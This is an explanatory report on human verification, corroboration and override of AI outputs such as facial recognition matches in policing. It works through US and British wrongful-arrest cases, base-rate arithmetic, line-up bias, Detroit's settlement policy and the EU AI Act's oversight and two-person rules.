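# Human verification and override requirements for AI-generated information used in policing

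## What does it mean for a person to verify AI output before police act?

Human verification in policing means having a person check an AI system's output before officers act on it. Police forces now receive names, alerts, scores and written text from such systems, and any of these can be wrong. Lawmakers, courts and police chiefs have mostly responded by permitting the software but requiring a person to examine its output before an officer stops, searches or arrests anyone, and giving that person the power to reject it. The protection this offers depends on what the check involves. Police in the United States have arrested innocent people after face searches that officers were meant to check, and experimenters have documented automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without weighing it properly against other information.

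### The kinds of AI output

An AI output is whatever the system delivers to police, whether a candidate face, an alert, a score or a piece of text. Some kinds are much easier for a person to check than others.

In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator uses software to compare a picture of an unknown person from a past event, called the probe image, with a database of known faces. The software produces a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces. Every police force in England and Wales runs these searches, according to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a guide from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. A factsheet with the same title and date reports over 25,000 searches a month on the national database alone.

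In live facial recognition, a camera, often on a police van, films people in a public place, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people police are looking for. The output is an alert that pairs a picture of the passer-by with one from the watchlist. An officer has to judge whether the two pictures show the same person before the passer-by walks away.

With operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name and searches a database from a phone. The person is present, so the officer can take a better picture or ask a question.

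Licence-plate readers photograph vehicles, turn the characters on the plate into text and compare the text with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. A match can be wrong because the software misread a character or because nobody removed a recovered car from the list.

Gun-detection systems search camera images for objects that look like firearms, or audio for sounds that resemble gunshots. They produce an alarm with a location, and usually a picture or recording that a person can examine.

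Risk scores estimate how likely a person is to offend or come to harm, or where crime is likely to occur. An officer can check whether the records used to produce a score belong to the right person, but nobody can verify the forecast when it arrives, because there is nothing yet to compare it with.

Language models, which generate text, now draft police reports from body-camera recordings and summarise case files. Their errors appear in fluent sentences, so a person has to check the text against the recording or file to find them.

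### One face search, from camera to arrest

Suppose a camera films a man robbing a shop at knifepoint, and a detective requests a face search using a still from the footage. Detroit has one of the most detailed written procedures for handling such a request, because the city accepted it when it settled a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest. The policy is an annex to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

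The request goes to an examiner in the department's intelligence unit, who must refuse it before any search takes place if the image is too poor, if the crime is not on a short list of serious offences, or if there is no reasonable suspicion that the person in the picture had a role in the crime. Reasonable suspicion means specific facts that would persuade an ordinarily prudent person that something criminal is going on. The last ground matters because even a perfect match would not identify the robber if the still showed a customer who left a minute before the robber came in.

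The software then finds the face in the picture, converts its features into a string of numbers called a template, and compares that template with those in the database, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. Each comparison yields a similarity score, and the faces with the highest scores make up the candidate list. The length of the list is adjustable. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), a test of an algorithm for police searches by Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, assumes a list of up to 200 faces but notes that operational lists may be shorter.

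A trained operator now compares the candidates with the probe image and may reject all of them. In Britain an operator who believes there is a match passes it to the investigating officer, who reviews it again. In Detroit a second examiner and a supervisor must also sign before the investigator receives anything. The investigator then gets a report with the original probe image and any edited version, a list of the features that make the image unreliable (low light, an odd angle, a covered face), and the date of the candidate's photograph.

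The investigator has to build the rest of the case. Before an arrest or a request for a warrant, two commanding officers must give written approval on a form with boxes for "approved" and "denied".

Six people in Detroit can stop this search from ending in an arrest: two examiners, a supervisor, the investigator and two commanders. But the examiners and their supervisor all compare the same two faces, so if the robber and the candidate look alike, all three can make the same mistake. No new information enters the process unless the investigator finds some.

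### Verification, corroboration and override

Say the software puts a man named Carter third on the list for the shop robbery.

Verification means that a person checks whether the output itself is correct. The operator puts the still beside Carter's custody photograph and compares the ears, the hairline and a scar on the chin. The operator is deciding only whether the two pictures show the same man.

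Corroboration is evidence, obtained independently of the AI output, that connects Carter to the offence. For example, a detective might get a warrant for his phone records and find that the phone was outside the shop during the robbery, or a laboratory might find his DNA on the knife that the robber dropped.

An override is a decision to reject, change or stop the output so that police do not act on it. The operator may see that the ears differ and remove Carter from the list. If the operator accepts the match, the detective can still drop Carter after learning that he was in prison that afternoon. (Detroit's form has a field for the candidate's incarceration status.) A commander can override the whole system by halting a live deployment because its alerts are repeatedly wrong.

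These checks can fail separately. An operator may verify correctly and Carter may still be innocent, because he was the customer and not the robber. If the operator verifies wrongly, a detective who never looks for corroboration will have no occasion to discover the mistake. An override also has to have an effect, so an operator who notes doubts about the ears but forwards Carter's name anyway has not overridden the result.

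Police documents sometimes use "corroborate" to mean "verify". The Detroit policy, for example, requires an examiner to "corroborate" a lead with at least one other examiner. In this report's terms that is a second verification, because the colleague reviews the same lead and adds no new fact about the robbery. Eurasia Review's opinion article *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* argues that human review is not independent evidence merely because a person has looked at the same photographs.

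### A lead, and the test of taking it away

Most police forces that use these systems describe the output as a lead, or in Britain as intelligence. A lead may direct an investigation but does not by itself prove identity or guilt. The Home Office factsheet describes a retrospective match as "only ever one piece of intelligence", and every Detroit lead report carries a warning in capitals that the result is not a positive identification. The Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) treats live alerts as lines of enquiry.

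A detective can label Carter a lead in the file, though, and still treat him as the culprit. Eurasia Review's article sets out a more useful safeguard, in which investigators take the name the software suggested out of the case file and check what reliable evidence still connects that person to the offence. If none does, there is no case yet, no matter how many people have signed the match.

If the detective puts Carter's photograph in a lineup and the shopkeeper picks him out, the identification may be weaker evidence than it looks. Carter is in the lineup only because software selected him, from a very large number of people, for looking like the robber. A shopkeeper who picks the man most like the robber may be repeating the software's choice. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024), whose lawyers brought the Detroit case, called the combination of a software match and a lineup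 "essentially" a rigged lineup. Without the match, the lineup no longer counts as evidence against Carter. The same is true of a witness's description of a narrow-faced man in his thirties, and of a detective's own opinion that the still resembles Carter.

The phone records and the DNA still count under this test, even though no detective would have looked at Carter's phone without the match. The test concerns what gives the evidence its weight, not how police came to look for it. If it excluded evidence because a lead prompted the search, it would exclude everything that any lead ever produced. A DNA match with the knife would be just as strong if Carter looked nothing like the man on the film, whereas the shopkeeper's choice rests on the same resemblance that put Carter on the list. Agreement on height is independent of the match because the software compared only faces, but it adds very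 little because so many men are the same height.

The test has to take a different form for live alerts. When a camera flags someone with an outstanding warrant, a court has already dealt with the grounds for arrest, but police still have to confirm that the person flagged is the one named in the warrant. They need evidence other than the alert, such as a document, a fingerprint or the person's answer to a question. In a retrospective search, the software identifies a possible suspect, and police still have to prove both who that person is and that they were involved in the crime.

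### Scores, thresholds and false matches

A similarity score is the system's measure of how alike two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. The scale varies between systems. Some British live systems use a scale from 0 to 1, and POST gives 0.6 as the setting in some of them. On the Idemia algorithm that the National Physical Laboratory tested, scores for true matches ran from 3,981 to 18,922. An officer can easily misread a score of 0.64 as "64 per cent sure".

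The threshold is the score above which the system reports a match or raises an alert. A false match occurs when the system links an image to the wrong person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the system to miss more people who are in the database. The laboratory's scientists showed this trade-off by running 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 searches for people who were not.

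| Threshold | Searches that found the right person, when present | Searches that returned a wrong person, when the right one was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,010 | 100% | 5% |
| 3,052 | 100% | 0% |
| 3,981 | 100% | 0% |
| 7,727 | 95% | 0% |
| 8,640 | 90% | 0% |

The algorithm made no errors between 3,052 and 3,981, but the test photographs were sharp, with the whole face visible and about 200 pixels between the eyes. Stills from shop ceiling cameras are seldom that good. The laboratory warned that scores shift with image quality, so police may have to adjust the threshold to the kind of picture they use. In an earlier round of tests, the US standards institute (NIST, 2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. Its scientists wrote that a human has to decide in such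 cases.

Police can also search without a similarity threshold. The system then returns the most similar faces in its database, however poor the matches are. If police have never photographed the robber, every face on the list belongs to someone else. Detroit's lead reports have to state this plainly.

### Western Australia: 0.00065% or 3.1%?

Error rates for these systems often sound very small, so it matters what the errors are a percentage of. In a live trial in Western Australia from 22 June to 31 October 2026, police parked marked camera vans 100 times across 43 locations and compared passers-by with an alert list of wanted, missing and restricted people. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported that after three months the system had scanned 905,117 faces and raised 209 alerts, 8 of them wrong. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live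 Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final count as 1,380,882 faces and 292 alerts, 9 of them wrong, with 122 arrests. The final errors were about 3% of alerts but less than 0.001% of faces scanned.

The police give the error rate as 0.00065%, or 9 false alerts among 1,380,882 faces scanned. This correctly describes the risk to a person who walks past the van, about one in 153,000. An officer deciding how carefully to check an alert before approaching someone needs to know what share of alerts pointed at the wrong person. That was 9 of 292, or 3.1% (about one in 32). At the three-month mark, the two rates were 0.0009% and 3.8%.

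Other deployments show how far apart the two can be.

| Deployment | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of faces scanned | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, 2026 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Metropolitan Police, London, 2024–25 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| South Wales Police, one football final, 2017 | 2,632 | 2,554 | not given | 97% |

The London counts come from POST and the Welsh ones from Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*, which also records that South Wales had no wrong alerts by 2022. Western Australia's rate of wrong alerts is about twice London's per face scanned and about six times London's per alert. Much of that gap probably reflects who walked past rather than how well the software worked, because the number of wrong alerts grows with the size of the crowd, while the number of correct ones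 depends on how many listed people are in it. At the Perth Royal Show, the Western Australian system scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts. If wrong alerts came at the trial's average rate, one or two of those 15 were wrong, or roughly a tenth. An officer at a family event should therefore trust an alert less than an officer at a place where many wanted people pass, even if the software and threshold are the same.

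The force's stated procedure is that officers check every alert before they act, considering the similarity of the images, the score and conditions such as lighting, and that an alert alone is not grounds for arrest. According to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), the police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that none of the nine people wrongly flagged was arrested and that each case led to a conversation and some questions. If so, comparing the images did not screen out any of the nine before an officer approached. The conversation worked as a safeguard because it caught the error, but it required these people to account for themselves to police.

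Civil-liberties groups dispute the official rate on other grounds. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia argued that the proper measure is how many of the 122 arrests end in conviction. But convictions don't measure the camera's accuracy, since a court may acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly. Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre made the stronger complaint that police had disclosed little about the rules governing the system. The published counts also leave out listed people whom the system missed, and they include a wrong alert only if someone discovered the error.

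### One in a million, 16.5 million times

Retrospective searches raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a single probe image meets an entire database. Britain's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, by POST's figure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software wrongly scores two different people above the threshold once in a million comparisons. One search then yields

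16,500,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 16.5

false matches on average, so about 16 innocent candidates. The chance that a search returns none is 0.999999 multiplied by itself 16.5 million times, which is less than one in ten million.

A detective who hears "one in a million" may take it to mean that Carter is almost certainly the robber. But if the robber is in the database, Carter is one of about 17 people who clear the threshold, and if the robber is not, Carter is one of 16 innocent people who do. The one-in-a-million figure is the same in both situations, so the detective cannot use it to determine which applies. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a classifier that uses the ranks of the top candidate's other photographs to estimate whether the person in the probe image is in the database. Detroit's lead reports contain the information needed for a rough version of this estimate, since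 they must state how many other pictures of the candidate the database holds.

The best current systems probably make fewer errors than the illustrative rate implies. For the live algorithm used in London and South Wales, the Home Office guide gives a worst-case chance of 1 in 6,000 that the system wrongly flags a passer-by against a list of 10,000 images, or 1 in 60 million per comparison. At that rate, a search of 16.5 million records would still return an innocent person about one time in four, and 25,000 searches a month would produce nearly 7,000 false candidates. These figures are only a guide to scale, because the national database runs on different software and crime-scene stills are often poor.

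The multiplication also assumes that a search works as millions of separate comparisons. NIST cautions that some search algorithms do not work this way, and that their developers have kept the false positive rate constant as the database grows. For those systems, 16 would be too high. To find out which kind it has bought, a force must test the algorithm on a database of the size it will search, with the kind of pictures its detectives submit.

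## How were innocent people arrested after a face search that officers were meant to check?

In many of the wrongful arrests that followed face searches in the United States and Britain, someone had checked the software's result. An officer compared two photographs and agreed with the match, or a witness picked the software's candidate from a line-up. The cases show what they looked at and what evidence they ignored.

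### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Nine months later police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The fullest account of the investigation is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which Dillon's lawyers filed in a federal lawsuit. It contains only one side's allegations, but the lawyers quote the investigator's notes and the warrant application.

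An officer photographed the restaurant's surveillance footage with his phone as it played on a computer screen. The man's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a larger neighbouring force, ran a face search and emailed the result to the investigator, who recorded it as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The ACLU believes that no second examiner reviewed the result, and that the sergeant did not say how many candidates the search had returned or how the others had scored. Without that information, the investigator could not tell whether 93% was a good score.

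The investigator did check the match himself by phoning Dillon the same afternoon. By Dillon's account, the investigator said he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. The investigator could have looked for the scar in the footage, but Dillon's lawyers say he never did and that he left the call out of the case file.

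Next he requested a photo line-up of Dillon and five other men. Ten weeks after the incident, a colleague showed it to the restaurant's manager. Nobody showed it to the girl. The manager had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer. She wrote that she was 100% sure it was Dillon.

Two days later a crime analyst searched the county's licence-plate readers and found no trace of either of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. Dillon could have come in another car. The manager's description of the suspect as a "regular customer" was stronger evidence against the match, because a man who lives 300 miles away is unlikely to visit a McDonald's regularly. The ACLU says the warrant application left out the plate search, the words "regular customer" and how far away Dillon lived. A judge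 signed the warrant on 1 August 2024.

Better evidence may have been available. The man had not ordered at the counter, so he had probably used a website or an app, and the restaurant might have had his phone number or payment details. Older footage of a regular customer might also have shown his face clearly. The lawyers believe that police asked for neither the customer details nor the older footage. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said of the case in 2025 that he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause. His remark appears in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), an article about another man whom Waters's deputies had wrongly identified.

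### Jalil Richardson and the two brothers

That man was Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina. In April 2025 a buyer in Jacksonville paid $30,000 for a car in a supermarket car park and learned it was stolen when he tried to register it. Police obtained video from the car park and a copy of the fake Georgia ID the seller had shown, according to Atlanta Black Star's *I Lost Everything* (2026). A face search using the video returned Richardson as an "85% match". The buyer then picked Richardson out of a photo line-up. The buyer's brother, who had been at the sale, also picked him out on a separate occasion.

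Richardson had been at work nearly 400 miles away. He said that before seeking the warrant, nobody contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, by Reason's count. His lawyer produced time sheets from his employer, but police and prosecutors did not accept them at first. By the time prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

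The sheriff's office rejected the idea that facial recognition had decided the arrest. In a statement that appears in Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, it said that the software had only suggested a possible suspect, that both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the seller, and that a judge had found probable cause. The prosecutors' office agreed that the match and the two identifications were enough. (The sheriff's statement also described the similarity score as a "probability rating", which it is not.)

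This is a better defence than the police had in Dillon's case, because half an hour is a long time to study a face and deputies obtained evidence besides the match. But both identifications relied on the same resemblance that had led the software to Richardson.

### Why a line-up can repeat the software's mistake

A photo line-up mixes the suspect with "fillers", people police know are innocent. It works best when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his face, such as his fingerprints on the till. If the suspect is innocent, he probably looks no more like the offender than the fillers do, and a witness who is guessing will usually pick a filler.

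A face search removes that protection by selecting suspects for their likeness to the offender. The ACLU adds that police choose fillers who resemble the suspect. If the suspect is an innocent lookalike, the fillers are matched to him and not to the offender, so he is likely to look more like the offender than any of them do.

Suppose, using invented figures, that witnesses pick the guilty man 80% of the time when he is in the line-up, an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, and an innocent lookalike chosen by software 60% of the time. Dividing 80% by either 10% or 60% gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the witness's choice is if the suspect is guilty than if he is innocent.

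| If innocent, the suspect is | Picked when guilty | Picked when innocent | Likelihood ratio | Chance of guilt after the pick, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an ordinary man | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| a lookalike chosen by software | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% |

Even if a second witness independently chooses the lookalike, the ratios multiply to about 1.8 and the chance of guilt rises to just 64%. It reaches 98% when two witnesses choose an ordinary suspect.

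A detective who has only a face match should often start by putting the chance that the candidate is the culprit well below 50%. Even if the robber was in the database, Carter, the imaginary candidate in the shop robbery, was one of about 17 people who scored above the threshold. If the shopkeeper picks him, his chance of being the robber rises from one in 17 to about one in 13.

The line-up is more useful when the witness does not pick the suspect. On the same figures, a witness fails to pick a guilty suspect 20% of the time and an innocent lookalike 40% of the time. A failure to pick the suspect therefore halves the odds that he is guilty, while a pick raises them by only a third. Police who show a face-search candidate to a witness should give more weight to a "no" than to a "yes".

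Real witnesses will differ from these numbers. Someone who knows the offender well may reject most lookalikes, which would push the ratio back towards 8. The sheriff's point about the 30 minutes is a similar argument, though both brothers still chose the wrong man. Larger databases have the opposite effect because they contain closer lookalikes. Florida's shared face-search system held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU.

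Detroit police arrested three innocent people after incorrect face-search results: Michael Oliver in July 2019, Robert Williams in January 2020 and Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. Each time, the search result led to a photo line-up that appeared to confirm it, and police then made the arrest. Oliver spent three days in custody and Williams about 30 hours. National media had reported Williams's arrest by June 2020, more than two and a half years before Woodruff's. Under the settlement of Williams's lawsuit, Detroit now forbids arrests based only on a face match and a line-up, and the ACLU says that Indiana has a similar ban. The ACLU also says that witnesses picked the wrong person from a photo line-up in more than half of the known American cases.

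In other cases an officer, rather than a witness, confirmed an incorrect match by eye. The ACLU says this led to the arrests of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland. Parks spent ten days in jail although he had been miles from the crime and had an alibi that police could have checked.

### Alvi Choudhury: officers looked and agreed

British police relied on an officer's visual comparison when they arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer in Southampton, on 8 January 2026. Thames Valley Police were investigating a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. They had searched the national database for a match to a still of the burglar, and the software returned Choudhury's custody photograph. Police had that photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

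The investigating officers compared the pictures and decided that they showed the same man. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that Choudhury thought the burglar in the still looked about 18, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no facial hair, whereas Choudhury has a beard. Only the curly hair was alike. The age of the custody photograph may explain part of the mistake. Choudhury's solicitor, Gould (2026), points out in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that it was over four years old and argues that officers made no allowance for this.

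Thames Valley asked the neighbouring Hampshire force to make the arrest. Hampshire officers took Choudhury into custody even though he offered them evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. He waited almost ten hours, mostly for Thames Valley officers to arrive and question him. He says they told him they had known he was not the suspect once they looked at the footage and his picture. If that is right, an adequate comparison of the images could have prevented the arrest.

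Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. A spokesperson said that officers based the arrest on their "own visual assessment" and that racial profiling played no part. The force had also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Both statements could be true, because the officers made their own judgement, but only about a face the software had selected. The officer who replied to his complaint saw no need to raise it as a wider lesson for the force, which was already reviewing facial recognition at a strategic level.

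At certain settings, the national system's false positive rate was 4.0% for Asian faces and 5.5% for black faces, against 0.04% for white faces, according to Wilding and Booth. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, found that police forces knew of the problem and lobbied to keep those settings because they produced more possible matches. The forces argued that the risk was small because a person would make the final decision about an arrest. In Choudhury's case, a person made that decision and got it wrong, although the case does not show that those settings caused his match.

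South Wales Police paid damages to a black man whom officers had wrongly arrested over stalking offences after he came 32nd on a candidate list. The software had rated 31 other faces as more similar to the suspect's, so the ranking alone can hardly explain why police chose him.

Choudhury is now suing Thames Valley for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, privacy and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

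### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

Officers can also be mistaken about which picture the software searched. In April and May 2025, a woman used fake IDs and stolen identities to take money from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo. A West Fargo investigator ran the photograph from one of the fake IDs through Clearview AI's facial recognition system. The system returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee, and Fargo's detectives received her name as a lead.

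The detectives assumed that West Fargo had also searched surveillance pictures of the woman in the bank, but it had searched only the ID photograph. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, explained the error in March 2026. He said in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* that a person who uses a fake ID is not necessarily the person in its photograph. Even a correct match would only have identified the person pictured on the card.

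Lipps's lawyers say the surveillance footage would have exposed the mistake. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, they allege that she and the woman on film had different facial features, builds and tattoos. The lawyers add that no witness from the banks identified her, in a passage quoted in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. They also allege that a West Fargo investigator considered the same lead and declined to seek a warrant, although the neighbouring police force acted on it.

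Armed officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent more than three months in jail in Tennessee before her transfer to North Dakota, though for part of that time she was also held for unrelated probation violations. Her lawyer then produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. The detective, the prosecutors and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges, and she left jail on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest. Detectives could have sought the same bank records before asking for a warrant.

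Fargo has since stopped using information from West Fargo's system and added oversight of face-search leads, but in court the city and the detective deny breaking the law. They say investigators used the match alongside other methods, and deny presenting it as a positive identification. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city did acknowledge having no written policy on facial recognition and no in-house training.

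### A correct match to the wrong man

In a Jacksonville case that became public in September 2026, the face search correctly identified the man in the photographs, but someone else had sent them. An undercover officer was posing as a 13-year-old girl on Skout, a dating app, when a man trying to arrange a meeting sent two photographs. Deputies ran them through Florida's shared system and found a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager, whom reporters call Nick to protect his identity. A known sex offender had copied the photographs from Nick's Facebook page, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

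Deputies arrested Nick on suspicion of soliciting a child online. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his two children, one of them a baby. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) puts his financial loss at $45,000. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but at least one police report remained.

The face match was correct, so a second examiner and a supervisor would have confirmed it, and a more careful comparison would not have prevented his arrest. But the photographs did not show who had sent them. To establish that, detectives needed evidence about the account, such as the phone or internet connection behind it.

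The lead officer is not on the local Brady List, a list prosecutors keep of officers whose testimony may not be credible. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) quotes a spokesman for the state attorney's office, who said officers generally go on the list for dishonesty or an arrest, "not for mistakes". So a later defendant's lawyer will not learn about Nick from the list.

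### How many cases are known?

The highest recent count, from Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police accountability, is at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in* reported the figure in September 2026. The ACLU had counted 15 by July. A few weeks earlier, Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had called Richardson at least the 14th.

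New cases account for some of the difference, and differing definitions probably account for the rest. The ACLU names 14 people arrested since 2019, including Dillon and Richardson. It also describes Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale and who maintains that the match was false. Including Lynch makes 15, but Reason describes the ACLU's 15 as arrests since 2019, which would exclude him. A count of incorrect matches would also exclude Nick, whose match was correct.

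Sometimes nobody outside the police can tell whether a wrongful arrest followed from a face search. Kylese Perryman spent five days in jail in Minnesota after police wrongly connected him with a carjacking and robberies in 2021. Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the software or a person had picked him, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023). In one account, analysts had tried facial recognition and found the images too unclear to use.

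These counts cannot be turned into an error rate because they include only arrests that became public, often years later. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, and the public learned of it in April 2026. Other people may never discover that a face search led police to them. Nate Freed-Wessler of the ACLU said that in some cases police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI.

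Calculating a rate of wrongful arrests also requires the total number of arrests that followed a face search, and none of the counts includes that total. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be 1.6% of 1,000 such arrests but 0.016% of 100,000. Even a complete record of searches would not provide the total, because many searches return nobody and many candidates never become suspects. Someone would have to record how many face searches led to an arrest and then find out how many of those arrests were of the wrong person.

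## What do European and British law require a person to do before police act?

From 2 December 2027, European Union law will require two trained people to confirm a face match separately before police act on it, though member states can exempt their police. Britain has no statute requiring an officer to compare the two pictures in a face match. Both legal systems already restrict fully automated decisions, but those restrictions would have done little for Alvi Choudhury, because Thames Valley officers looked at the pictures before they had him arrested.

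The main European law is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. It distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it (here, a police force). Most of its rules on human checks apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification and several other policing tools, such as some software that estimates how likely a person is to offend.

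The AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a remote biometric identification system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. This covers live and retrospective facial recognition but not licence-plate readers, which recognise vehicles. Operator-initiated facial recognition is harder to classify, because a person who stands still for an officer's phone is arguably actively involved.

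### Five things an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the full text of the fourth paragraph, which lists what a provider must enable the person in charge of oversight to do.

Item (a) is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice when it goes wrong. In the shop robbery, the operator should know that the software performs worse on a dim still from a ceiling camera, and should notice if several unrelated searches in one morning all return Carter.

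Item (b) is to remain aware of automation bias. The Act stresses this for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which covers most police uses.

Item (c) is to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools and methods are available. The investigator who recorded a "93% match" to Robert Dillon could not have done this, because he did not know how the other candidates had scored. A provider whose screen shows a percentage without explaining it would have trouble meeting this item.

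Under item (d), the override, the overseer must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output. An operator can therefore refuse to search with an unusable image, or remove Carter from the list after a search.

Item (e) is to intervene in the system's operation or halt it with a stop button or something similar, leaving it in a safe state. This matters more for a camera van than for a database search, which ends by itself.

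Article 14(4) requires the provider to give the operator five abilities, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not oblige the operator to use them. An operator could understand both the software and automation bias and still approve each candidate after a two-second glance.

As deployers, police must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. An analyst who cannot refuse a detective's request lacks authority, however skilled she is at comparing faces, and one who has to review 200 candidates in a morning probably lacks support. The Act sets no examination or minimum hours of training, so a regulator or court would have to decide what was "necessary" for a given system. Police must also follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six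 months unless other law provides otherwise. They must suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Two people for each identification

Article 14(5) goes further for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. "Action" is broad enough to include approaching someone. In Western Australia, officers approached nine people whom the cameras had wrongly flagged. Under the European rule, two people would have had to confirm each of those alerts first.

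The Act doesn't define "separately". Read strictly, it means the second examiner must reach a view without knowing what the first decided, but on a looser reading each only has to look at the pictures and sign. The Act's preamble makes the requirement easier to meet. In the extract reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. A van operator and the officer standing beside him could therefore qualify. Article 12 requires the system to log who verified each result, so an inspector could at least establish whether two people took part.

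The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate. A police chief cannot grant this exemption. But the Act sets no test for what is disproportionate, and a parliament might exempt every police search on the ground that second examiners cost too much. Police could then arrest someone after one person had checked the match, while a stadium in the same city using the same software, if data-protection law allowed it, would still need two people to confirm a match before turning someone away. The police would still have to assign trained overseers and follow the limits on relying solely on the output.

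Even without an exemption, the rule requires only verification, so it would not have protected Nick, the Jacksonville father whom the software matched correctly.

### When does a decision rest "solely" on the output?

Any requirement for corroboration has to come from another part of the Act. In the copy published by Prighter, a compliance firm, Article 5(3) forbids decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person and are based solely on the output of a live system. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the preamble, repeats the prohibition. Article 26(10) sets the same limit for police who use retrospective systems. An arrest clearly has an adverse legal effect, but a few questions in the street probably don't, so these clauses might not protect a wrongly flagged passer-by from being questioned.

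The word "solely" is difficult to apply. Suppose the software returns Carter as a match, an officer compares the pictures and agrees, and police arrest him. A lawyer for the police can argue that the arrest rested on the officer's judgement as well as the software's match. Thames Valley Police argued similarly when they said officers had made their "own visual assessment". Carter's lawyer can answer that the officer studied only the software's output, and that there is no evidence against Carter without the match.

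The structure of the Act somewhat supports Carter's lawyer. If two people's agreement were enough to stop a decision from being based "solely" on the output, Article 26(10) would add nothing wherever the two-person rule already applied, and courts tend to avoid readings that make a provision redundant. The police lawyer can fairly reply that the clause would still matter in countries that exempt police from the two-person rule. Article 26(10) does not yet apply, so no court has had to choose between these readings.

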